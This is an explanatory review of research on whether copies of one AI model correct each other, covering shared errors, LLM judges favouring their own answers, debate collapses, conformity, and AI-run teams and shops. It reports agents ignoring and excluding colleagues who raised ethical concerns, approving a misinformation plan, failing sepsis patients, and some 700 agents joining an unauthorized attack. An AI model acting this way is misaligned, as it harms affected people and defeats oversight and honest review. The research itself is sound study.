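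Mixing suppliers can still help, but the group needs some way of telling which model is right. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right 98 per cent of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 per cent). Even a perfect way of choosing between models can't help when all of them are wrong. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on the same 17, more than twice as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

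### Judging a copy's work

Organizations also use models to check work, and a checker that makes the same systematic error as the author will approve that error. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because the judges marked wrong answers that they also gave as correct.

Models may also favour their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The quality of the answers did not explain the difference.

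Some earlier research exaggerated this self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. The harmful cases occurred mostly when the judge could not do the task well. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether judges that had failed on a question favoured another model's answer as readily as their own. After they corrected for this, only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

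A model's name alone now seems to have little effect on how some leading models judge work. Anthropic tested whether its models gave transcripts higher marks when the prompt attributed them to Claude. *Section 4b*, a summary of the results, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but that the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably. A model without this bias can still miss an error that it would have made itself.

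A model can also review work differently when it did that work earlier in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed that models often corrected an error from an outside source but not the same error in their own output. Inserting a word such as "But" after the error led them to correct more of these mistakes, so they had the necessary knowledge. A copy in a new conversation would see the work as somebody else's, so it might avoid this problem despite having the same training.

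### A fresh copy or a different model

Having a model review its own work in a new conversation has brought a small gain so far. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the work, planted the errors and reviewed the results. Review in a new session scored 28.6 per cent on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. Review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, which was not reliably worse. A second review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7 per cent, mainly because it raised false alarms and missed errors where a review in a new session did not.

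In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also scored the reviews with an automatic matching program that nobody had checked by hand, and could not verify the records of the Claude reviews against the original output.

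In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two newer models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review and rewrite them without running the code. The table gives the share of programs that passed the tests.

| Author | No review | Review by a copy | Review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
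| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) |

A copy of GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of the model's 33 failed programs, so many of those failures were not systematic. Xiang and colleagues did not test a second attempt from scratch, so the experiment does not show whether reviewing was better than trying again. Claude did no better when a copy reviewed its work, and did worse when the reviewer was a different model that was weaker at the task.

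A strong model's errors may also be hard for any reviewer to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's mathematics than in other models' work. Shared training therefore cannot fully explain Gemini's difficulty with its own errors.

Current AI models catch more faulty code when set to higher effort, but they still miss much of it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 55 faulty code changes written by various AI agents. Opus 5.5 accepted 67 per cent of them at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share. But for 32 of the changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes an AI code-review tool.

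A copy is more likely to find errors if it does something the author did not. *VeriHarness* (2026) suggests that a checker running on the same model can compare several attempts, focus on one claim, look up a source or follow a checklist based on past failures. At the hospital, a copy told to look up the latest flood map could correct the 1.2-metre figure, while a copy that only reread the plan probably would not.

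### Long plans and organizational decisions

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini into a part that was consistent across runs and a part that varied. The varying part made up a larger share of the total error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Averaging several answers reduced the varying part but left the consistent part unchanged.

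Copies working separately on a long plan might differ more than copies answering a short question. But an organization cannot average two building designs to cancel out their errors, and it may be unable to undo a bad step. Even if a larger share of the copies' errors are random slips, they do not necessarily make fewer systematic errors.

Each of these error measurements depends on a known answer, a program's tests or a list of planted errors. They do not show how often copies would overlook the same risk in a budget, a merger or a hospital's emergency plan. Such decisions involve many connected judgements, and their results may take years to appear. Most of the repeated-answer experiments gave every copy the same question and information, whereas copies in an organization could have different files and duties. Those differences might make their errors less correlated, but nobody has measured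 by how much.

Evidence is scarce even for software design documents. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) is about a method that uses fresh sessions to review such documents. A literature search conducted for the paper in November 2026 found reports from practitioners but no controlled comparison of the method's software with a single fresh reviewer.

Researchers could plant flaws in realistic plans, count the flaws that every copy of a model misses, and compare that with the number that every member of a panel of people or different models misses. Human experts should choose the flaws. If the model under test chose them, as in Song's experiments, the test would leave out any flaw the model could not think of.

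## Whether copies of one AI model correct each other in discussion

A vote among nine copies of a model can remove mistakes that only a few copies make in the hospital's fuel calculation, but not the flood error that they all share. If the copies also read one another's working, a copy that made a mistake might find it, but might also persuade the others to accept it. They would have no disagreement about the flood level to discuss, because they would all make the same error.

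In 2023 Yilun Du and four colleagues proposed multi-agent debate, in which instances of a model criticize one another's answers until they agree. According to *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), this improved the models' reasoning and factual accuracy. In the usual protocol, each copy first answers the question alone. Each copy then receives what the others wrote and keeps or changes its answer, and this step repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer. A panel is homogeneous when all its participants are copies of one model.

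A debate uses several copies and several rounds, so it should beat a single answer from one copy even if the discussion is useless. To test whether the discussion helps, researchers have to compare the final vote with the first vote, or with the vote of copies that had the same number of rounds but never read one another's answers.

### Collapses and corrections

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a model debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds, then compared the final vote with the first. Most of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many subjects. The prompt told each copy to defend its position unless it found a genuine logical error in its own reasoning. They counted collapses, in which a right majority turned wrong, and corrections, in which a wrong majority turned right.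 For one panel of copies of the Chinese model GLM-4.6, the 200 questions divided as follows.

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| First majority wrong | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The debate changed the result on 11 questions. It corrected five wrong answers but turned six right answers wrong, so accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent.

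Across 6,925 debates, Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses. All but two occurred in the 6,525 debates among four small models that they ran on their own computers. They calculated that stopping these panels after the first vote would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. The table below gives the figures for each model, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

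| Model | Debates | Right majorities that collapsed | Wrong majorities corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 (8%) | 98 (10%) | +0.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 (10%) | 174 (16%) | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 (5%) | 461 (39%) | +19.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 (5%) | 71 (49%) | +34.0 points |

More than half of the 804 corrections came from Qwen3-4B. Without the two Qwen models, debate would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. The overall result is therefore good evidence against stopping every discussion, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much a new model would gain from discussion.

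Stopping every debate would be worthwhile only if a collapse did at least 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction. That seems unlikely, since both leave the hospital with a wrong answer.

Model families also differed in how often they lost a correct majority. The rate was zero for DeepSeek, 0.3 per cent for Google, 1.5 for OpenAI, 2.2 for Anthropic, 8.5 for Meta, 10.2 for Microsoft's Phi and 25.1 for Qwen. The Qwen figure is misleading because most answers from four of its six models stopped before reaching a conclusion. When Li and colleagues reran those four without the long reasoning that had used up the space, their rates fell from 22–48 per cent to 2.4–6.5 per cent. With the new figures, the Qwen average would be about 4 per cent.

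A family's rate of losing right majorities can also depend on the task and on which model represents the family. Anthropic's rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost two of 93. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which the family comparison left out, lost 46 of 411, or 11 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost none on MMLU-Pro, but on graduate-level science questions it lost ten of 111 right majorities and corrected 47 of 87 wrong ones.

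A model that changes its answers more often during debate does not necessarily lose correct majorities more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost correct majorities four times as often.

### Debate compared with revising alone

A copy may improve its answer simply because it is prompted to reconsider. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this on three small models, using teams of ten copies. In the debates, each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice after reading the other nine. In a second condition, each copy revised twice but saw only its own earlier answer. In a third, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, which showed whether extra text alone affected its answers. The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and difficult university-level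 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

| Model and test | One copy, one answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, university questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
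| Ministral-3-8B, university questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, university questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

In the first row, comparing debate only with a single copy could exaggerate its benefit. Qwen's debating team was more than twice as accurate as a single copy, but copies that never communicated were slightly more accurate still. Revising alone was more accurate than debate in all six rows, although both Llama differences could easily be due to chance. Debate also required the models to process 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. On the university questions, one Qwen copy told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7 per cent, against 60.7 per cent for the debating team, and used less than a twentieth of the text.

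The worst result was Ministral's on arithmetic, where copies with the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time in the last round of debate. In 100 cases, the team was right when its copies revised their answers alone but wrong when they debated. In 96 of these, at least one copy had the right answer before the debate, and in 56, most copies did.

These results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies make different comparisons. The 804 corrections show that debate can be better than stopping after the first vote, while Bertalanič and Fortuna show that revising alone can be better than debate. Both experiments included Llama-3.1-8B, and debate made little difference to it in either.

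The conflict is sharper in a follow-up by Li and colleagues, which also compared debate with revising alone. Both conditions started from the same first answers. In 12 combinations of model and test, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. Much of this gap arose because three copies that revise separately more often end with three different answers, and the researchers counted such ties as wrong. When they instead gave each tie the average score from picking one of the tied answers at random, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate.

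Ten copies are less likely than three to end in a tie, which may explain part of the remaining difference. Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed each copy only about 100 words of every other copy's reasoning, and a sound argument is harder to recognize when part of it is missing. Their arithmetic problems required a calculated answer, while the other study's questions were multiple choice. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so their effects are uncertain.

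Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. When Bertalanič and Fortuna first ran Ministral on the university questions, 82 per cent of its answers in the last round of debate reached the limit before stating a conclusion. Raising the limit reduced debate's disadvantage from 26 points to 3.

Models that reason at length before answering give mixed results. On 100 university questions, ten copies of a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 90 per cent after debate and 87 per cent after revising alone, but debate did slightly worse on arithmetic. Li's team tested reasoning models in 11 settings and found both collapses and corrections in every one. Debate produced more right answers than revising alone in all 11, and in seven the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, it had fewer collapses but also fewer corrections.

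Revising alone compared well with discussion in these experiments partly because every copy had the same question and the same information. Human groups with a hidden profile need to talk because each member has facts that the others lack. Copies would also need to talk if one had a hospital's flood map and another had the building plan, because neither could find the conflict between them by rereading its own answer.

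### Panels that mix models

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried mixed teams, with five copies each of two models. They compared each mixed team with a team of ten copies of the better of its two models. Two mixed teams took two tests, both with debate and with each copy revising alone, which gave eight comparisons. The mixed team did worse in six of them.

| Mixed team | Test | Mixed team after debate | Better single-model team after debate |
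|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | Arithmetic | 33.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen and Llama | University questions | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | Arithmetic | 62.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama and Ministral | University questions | 48.0% | 62.0% |

The only large gain, 22.7 points, came from two models that did badly at arithmetic in teams of their own. During their debates, the share of problems on which at least one copy had the right answer rose from 54 to 67 per cent, so the discussion produced some correct answers that no copy had at the start. The result comes from a single run of 100 problems.

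The largest failure, by the mixed team of Qwen and Llama, is also doubtful because the debate cannot account for all of it. Before any discussion, at least one member of that team had the right answer to only 19 per cent of the arithmetic problems, compared with 40 per cent for ten copies of Qwen and 45 per cent for ten copies of Llama. Five copies of Llama should do almost as well as ten on this measure.

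In three small trials with panels of different models, Li and colleagues found that debate added 14 correct answers per 200 questions in one trial, six in another and none in the third. In each trial, between 20 and 28 of the first votes were ties, and the results depended on the rule for breaking them. Mixed panels can evidently gain from discussion, but these trials do not show that mixing models is better than using copies of the best one.

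### Drift without a group, and the effect of group size

Copies may come to agree because they influence one another, or because each drifts towards the answer its training favours. Fadel and colleagues separated these two effects by running the same copies with and without a group. They gave 25 copies of a small model different roles, such as nurse or accountant, and opinions balanced between the two sides of a political question. The copies then discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or left- and right-wing politics for ten rounds. In the solo version, each copy started with the same first reply as in the group discussion but then saw only its own earlier text. A different model scored every reply on a seven-point scale. Its scores matched a human reader's 62 per cent of the time and were within one point 92.5 per cent of the time.

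The solo copies lost 44 per cent of the variance in their opinions without reading anyone else's. Groups lost between 70 and 86 per cent, depending on who could read whom, and ended less varied than the solo copies in 98 of 108 runs. Roughly half of the groups' loss would therefore have happened without discussion, but without the solo version all of it would have been attributed to discussion. Part of the solo loss may come from the instructions, because only the first prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the assigned opinion.

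Although the two sides began evenly matched, the groups did not settle on a compromise. In 53 of the 108 runs, every copy that still had an opinion finished on the same side. The questions have no correct answer, so the experiment shows a loss of variety, not an increase in error. That loss still matters to an organization that wants copies to act as separate reviewers, because their agreement after a discussion may add little to a single copy's opinion.

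A group can even settle on a different position from the one its members prefer individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), pairs of copies repeatedly chose between two words. They gained points for picking the same word and lost points for picking different ones, and each copy remembered its last five rounds. Individual copies of four models had almost no preference between "her" and "his". But groups of 24 copies of Qwen's QwQ-32B or Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of 24 copies of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his". Individual Llama copies preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

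Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group of copies of a given model that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues simulated the large groups using recorded probabilities of each model's choices, and checked the method against direct runs of the models.

Their game gives a reason to doubt that a test of three or ten copies can predict how hundreds would behave. It does not show that larger groups make more mistakes, because it rewards agreement and neither word is a correct answer.

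### Whether copies conform for human reasons

Some of Asch's subjects found it unbearable to oppose everyone else in the room. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that models conform for a different reason: training on human ratings can reward them for agreeing with their users. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not compare models with and without such training. They also call the result groupthink, but Janis would have required much more. The teams had no leader, outside threat or attachment to one another, and the researchers did not check for most of his eight symptoms.

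Their main measure of conformity also probably overstates it. They report that up to 85.5 per cent of copies adopted the most common answer among the other copies. In the tables for the mixed teams and the reasoning model, however, this rate includes every copy whose answer matched the most common one, even if it had given that answer from the start. The reasoning model scored between 94 and 97 per cent on this measure but changed no more than about 6 per cent of its answers in any round. The main figures seem to use the same count, since copies that had read only unrelated text still scored about 25 per cent on questions with four options, the rate expected by chance. The share of right answers that copies abandoned is better evidence of harm.

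Only part of that share comes from social influence. Ministral's arithmetic score fell from 48.3 per cent when copies revised alone to 31.3 per cent when they read unrelated text, and to 20.7 per cent when they read one another's answers. More than half of the drop therefore occurred without the copies seeing one another's answers.

Li and colleagues tested what makes a single copy change its mind. They challenged its answer with arguments of four strengths, and half the time added that other experts agreed with the challenge. Across the seven model families, those that yielded more often to these challenges also tended to have more collapses in debate (rank correlation 0.89). The additional effect of mentioning other experts had almost no correlation with collapses (−0.07). Models that collapse often therefore seem easy to talk out of an answer in general, rather than especially sensitive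 to being outnumbered. They also tend to be weaker at the task, since accuracy before the debate predicted collapses almost as well as yielding to challenges did.

The prompt can greatly change how often a model gives up its answer when challenged. Mistral Small 4 did so in 42 per cent of challenges under an ordinary prompt, 7 per cent when the prompt said that group agreement was irrelevant, and 64 per cent when it said that groups are often right. All 22 models in this test changed their answers more often when the prompt said groups are often right than when it said agreement was irrelevant, although for a few the difference was tiny. The tendency looks more like following instructions than a fear of being the only one to disagree, because one sentence in the prompt can almost remove it.

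Copies also show little sign of private doubt. In one version of their experiment, Fadel and colleagues asked each copy for both a public reply and a private one that no other copy would see. The private opinions ended up no more varied than the public ones. Asch's subjects, by contrast, made only about a third as many errors when they wrote their answers down. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt encouraged copies to rely on their own view in public, which may have narrowed the gap between their public and private opinions. But the result suggests that a secret vote after a discussion among copies would reveal few objections.

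A simpler explanation, which requires no emotion, is that a copy that reads nine identical answers may treat them as nine pieces of evidence. That would be reasonable if the other nine had worked independently, but copies of one model share so many errors that nine answers may provide little more evidence than one. A copy that changes a right answer for this reason still conforms in the sense used here, which is dropping a correct judgement because others disagree. The remedy would be to correct how much weight it gives to their agreement, rather than to make dissent feel safer.

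### Remedies and their measured effects

Collecting initial answers takes little effort, but it has to happen before any discussion. In the groups that Fadel and colleagues studied, between 62 and 69 per cent of the total loss of variety had occurred by the second round, when copies first read one another's views. The first vote should not simply replace the last one, given the 804 lost corrections, but it can serve as a warning. Among debates that began with a majority for the right answer, those with initial disagreement were much more likely to collapse. Li and colleagues calculated that, given one debate that collapsed and one that did not, the first answers alone would identify the collapsed one about 88 per cent of the time.

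The warning is harder to act on, because disagreement also comes before corrections. Li's team tried restoring the first majority whenever the first round of debate overturned it. In the original data, this prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. After they reran the models whose answers had been cut off, it prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections. An organization would probably do better to send the disputed questions to a different model or a person than to choose between the two votes by a fixed rule.

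Asking copies how confident they were helped very little. Before discussion, 79 to 96 per cent of the confidence scores Bertalanič and Fortuna collected were 100 out of 100. Copies rated their right answers only 1.6 to 4.6 points higher than their wrong ones, and on the university questions this gap was smaller after debate than after copies revised their answers alone. Giving more weight to confident copies would therefore have changed few results. Larger models may judge their own answers better, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test them.

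Limiting what each copy reads saves money but doesn't make the group more accurate. When Qwen's copies each saw two colleagues' answers instead of nine, accuracy stayed within a point on both tests and the amount of text fell by more than half. Making the first answers more random also had little effect on accuracy. The share of university questions that at least one copy got right rose from 75 to 80 per cent, but after debate the group got only one more question right per 100.

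Protecting minority views had the largest effect on variety. The most successful method that Fadel and colleagues tried removed the copies' names, merged nearly identical arguments, and brought back earlier arguments for a side that had almost disappeared. It also accepted a copy's change of opinion only if the copy moved in the same direction regardless of which side's arguments it read first. If a copy kept the same opinion for too long, the software had it consider a case for the opposite side.

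| Result after ten rounds, out of 108 groups | Ordinary discussion | Minority views protected |
|---|---|---|
| All copies held exactly the same opinion | 21 | 0 |
| Opinions differed in strength, but all were on one side | 32 | 5 |
| Average variance of opinions | 0.113 | 0.226 |
| Variance had fallen by half at some point | 105 | 91 |

Most groups still lost at least half their variety, typically about one round later than before, so the method works best in short discussions. The model that measured the opinions also helped to decide which changes to accept, which could exaggerate the benefit. The questions had no right answers, so they can't show whether the minority views that survived were worth protecting. The rule that made copies slower to give up a view would also make them slower to give up a wrong one, and on test questions with known answers, most of the changes debate made to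 the majority's verdict were corrections.

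## Challenge and error correction in organizations run by copies of one model

The copies in the debate experiments only had to answer questions. In an organization, they would also have to divide up work, pass on information and decide whose job it was to object. Some writers expect organizations of copies to act more as a unit than human organizations do, because their members would have the same goals. That unity could also reduce the internal challenge that stops bad plans.

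### Proposals for firms and agencies of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do their work. An organization could test copies of one such emulation for loyalty, then replace each copy after a short period with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience could change its values. Shulman thought these copies could staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", which might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

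In a 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined AI copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, setting every product's strategy and reviewing every change to the code. Such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own aims instead of the owner's. It could run much more "as the product of a single mind" than a human firm can. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that this picture was roughly right. He also expected some variety, since the firm could train specialized copies or duplicate whole teams with complementary skills.

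The economist Robin Hanson doubted Shulman's version. In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and that people already get many of the benefits of coordination from contracts, trade and property rights. He also expected an organization of short-lived copies to innovate less, because copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge back into one mind. Error correction could suffer similarly, because an organization that deletes a copy at the end of its shift loses anything the copy noticed but did not write down.

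### The argument that coherence costs challenge

The case against such organizations can be set out in four steps:

1. People in human organizations look for flaws in one another's plans partly because they gain from finding them.
2. Copies that want the same outcome gain nothing from a colleague's failure, so they look less hard.
3. Copies share blind spots, so a copy that does look will miss much of what the plan's author missed.
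4. Bad plans that a human organization would have stopped therefore go ahead.

Rivalry produces scrutiny. A sales director who would lose budget to a new product has a reason to look for errors in its forecast, just as the opposed advocates in the economists' models have a reason to find flaws in each other's cases. But rivals also attack sound plans and hide facts that would help a competitor, and they may ignore a bad plan that does not affect them. The Joint Chiefs, for example, thought it impertinent to volunteer opinions on the CIA's plan for Cuba.

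The second step is the weakest. A copy that wants a product to succeed has good reason to find out whether it will fail. Hong and Page's agents all had the same objective and still improved on one another's solutions. Shared confidence is a more likely obstacle than shared goals, because copies that all expect a plan to work will see little point in testing it.

The third step is better supported, since repeated answers from one model tend to share most of their errors, at least on short questions. But bad plans will not necessarily pass, because an organization can learn about its mistakes from sources other than its members' opinions. Human organizations also pass bad plans.

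### Replies to the argument

Defenders of such organizations can point to four advantages. Copies have no careers to protect, they can work from different information, they can answer without seeing one another's answers, and the organization can check their work against tests, proofs and outcomes. These advantages help with different failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors, from "monoculture collapse", in which agents on similar models fail on the same cases.

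| Reply | If a copy has a doubt but drops or hides it | If no copy has the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Copies need not fear for their careers | Removes one reason for silence | No help |
| Copies can have different information | Gives the doubter evidence to cite | Helps if the missing fact is in one copy's files |
| Copies can answer separately | Records the doubt before others can influence it | Catches errors that vary from run to run, but not those that every run repeats |
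| Tests, proofs and outcomes can check the plan | Can reveal the flaw even if the doubter says nothing | Helps if the check covers the flaw |

Before the Bay of Pigs, Arthur Schlesinger worried that speaking up would give him a reputation as a nuisance. That concern would not apply to a copy of a model, which has no career, but its training or a sentence in its prompt might still lead it to give way.

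Collecting separate answers protects an organization of copies against conformity better than anything available to a human committee. Committee members cannot forget their chairman's opinion once they have heard it, but the organization can start new copies that have never heard it and ask them the same question.

An organization run by copies of one model can also control what new copies read. NASA's reviewers came to accept O-ring damage partly because earlier reviews had accepted it. A new copy given the original design requirement and the flight data, but not the earlier approvals, might treat the damage as a warning. If it also read the approvals, it could accept the damage for the same reason the reviewers did.

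Even a trivial difference between prompts can stop copies from all doing the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents divided their requests between two resources. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to one resource and at least two to the other. The researchers gave each agent in a group a different random number. For one model, total requests for the first resource barely changed, from 160 to 158 of 216, but choices within groups varied enough that nine of the 24 groups finished every job. The random numbers contained no information about the jobs, so this method can help copies divide up work or try different approaches, but it cannot supply knowledge they all lack.

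### Teams in which nobody checked the whole

Experiments on longer tasks suggest another way copies can miss a flaw. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The teams wrote consulting proposals or built software in tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

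In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored the emails and then left those agents out of later ones. The concerns came from agents with broad roles, not from those with narrow jobs such as financial projections, although all had the same weights. In one software team, an agent approved a colleague's plan that would have promoted misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. A shared blind spot cannot explain these cases, because at least one copy had the concern or the better answer.

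The gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5 in the consulting tasks and one of the two software tasks, but not in the other software task. The gap did not reliably appear with the GPT models tested.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*, using the same two software tasks and five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it would have to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

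In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

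The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the estimated improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
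| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change anyone's code. Appointing a lead worked well on the sepsis program but hardly at all on the recommender, where a group chat did slightly better. Only combining the lead with the specification helped substantially on both. Results also varied by model. On the sepsis program, a group chat raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having programmers review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis program, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably close it either.

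Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw it miss patients and tried to fix it. In ordinary teams, an agent saw such harm in only about 27 per cent of runs. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis program but only 16 per cent on the recommender. The researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them, so even the 84 per cent figure does not establish the cause.

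This failure differs from a shared blind spot because a single copy of the same model often noticed the problem. It also differs from social conformity because in most team runs no copy had looked, so none had a doubt to suppress. The experiment is an imperfect measure of error correction, since a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect greater caution rather than better detection of mistakes.

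Agents with different interests do not necessarily challenge one another usefully. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams that gave each user a separate agent. When users shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while a team whose members could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent. Larger teams left more of the work undone. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

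In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent patients a same-day appointment. When the facts arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents failed to book some of these patients. In 80 per cent of those failures, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. The agents did not act on what they knew, like members of a hidden-profile group who hear all the evidence and still choose wrongly. Clearer instructions raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

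These results favour coherence for dividing up a budget or a calendar, where the researchers had already defined a good outcome. They provide little evidence on whether a single agent would notice that its goal or plan was mistaken. Agents can also adopt a common course of action that nobody gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an unauthorized attack in July 2026.

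### An AI manager and an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a small hierarchy of copies in a real business. A version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop had lost money in an earlier phase, partly because Claudius gave customers discounts and free items when they asked. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius.

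Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after the manager arrived, and Claudius, the shopkeeper, gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the full price of the goods. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thought the manager might have made things worse, and that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

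Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan at once. The agents may have known about the law from the model's training data but had no reason to think of it. A copy instructed to check every unusual contract for legal problems might have found the law.

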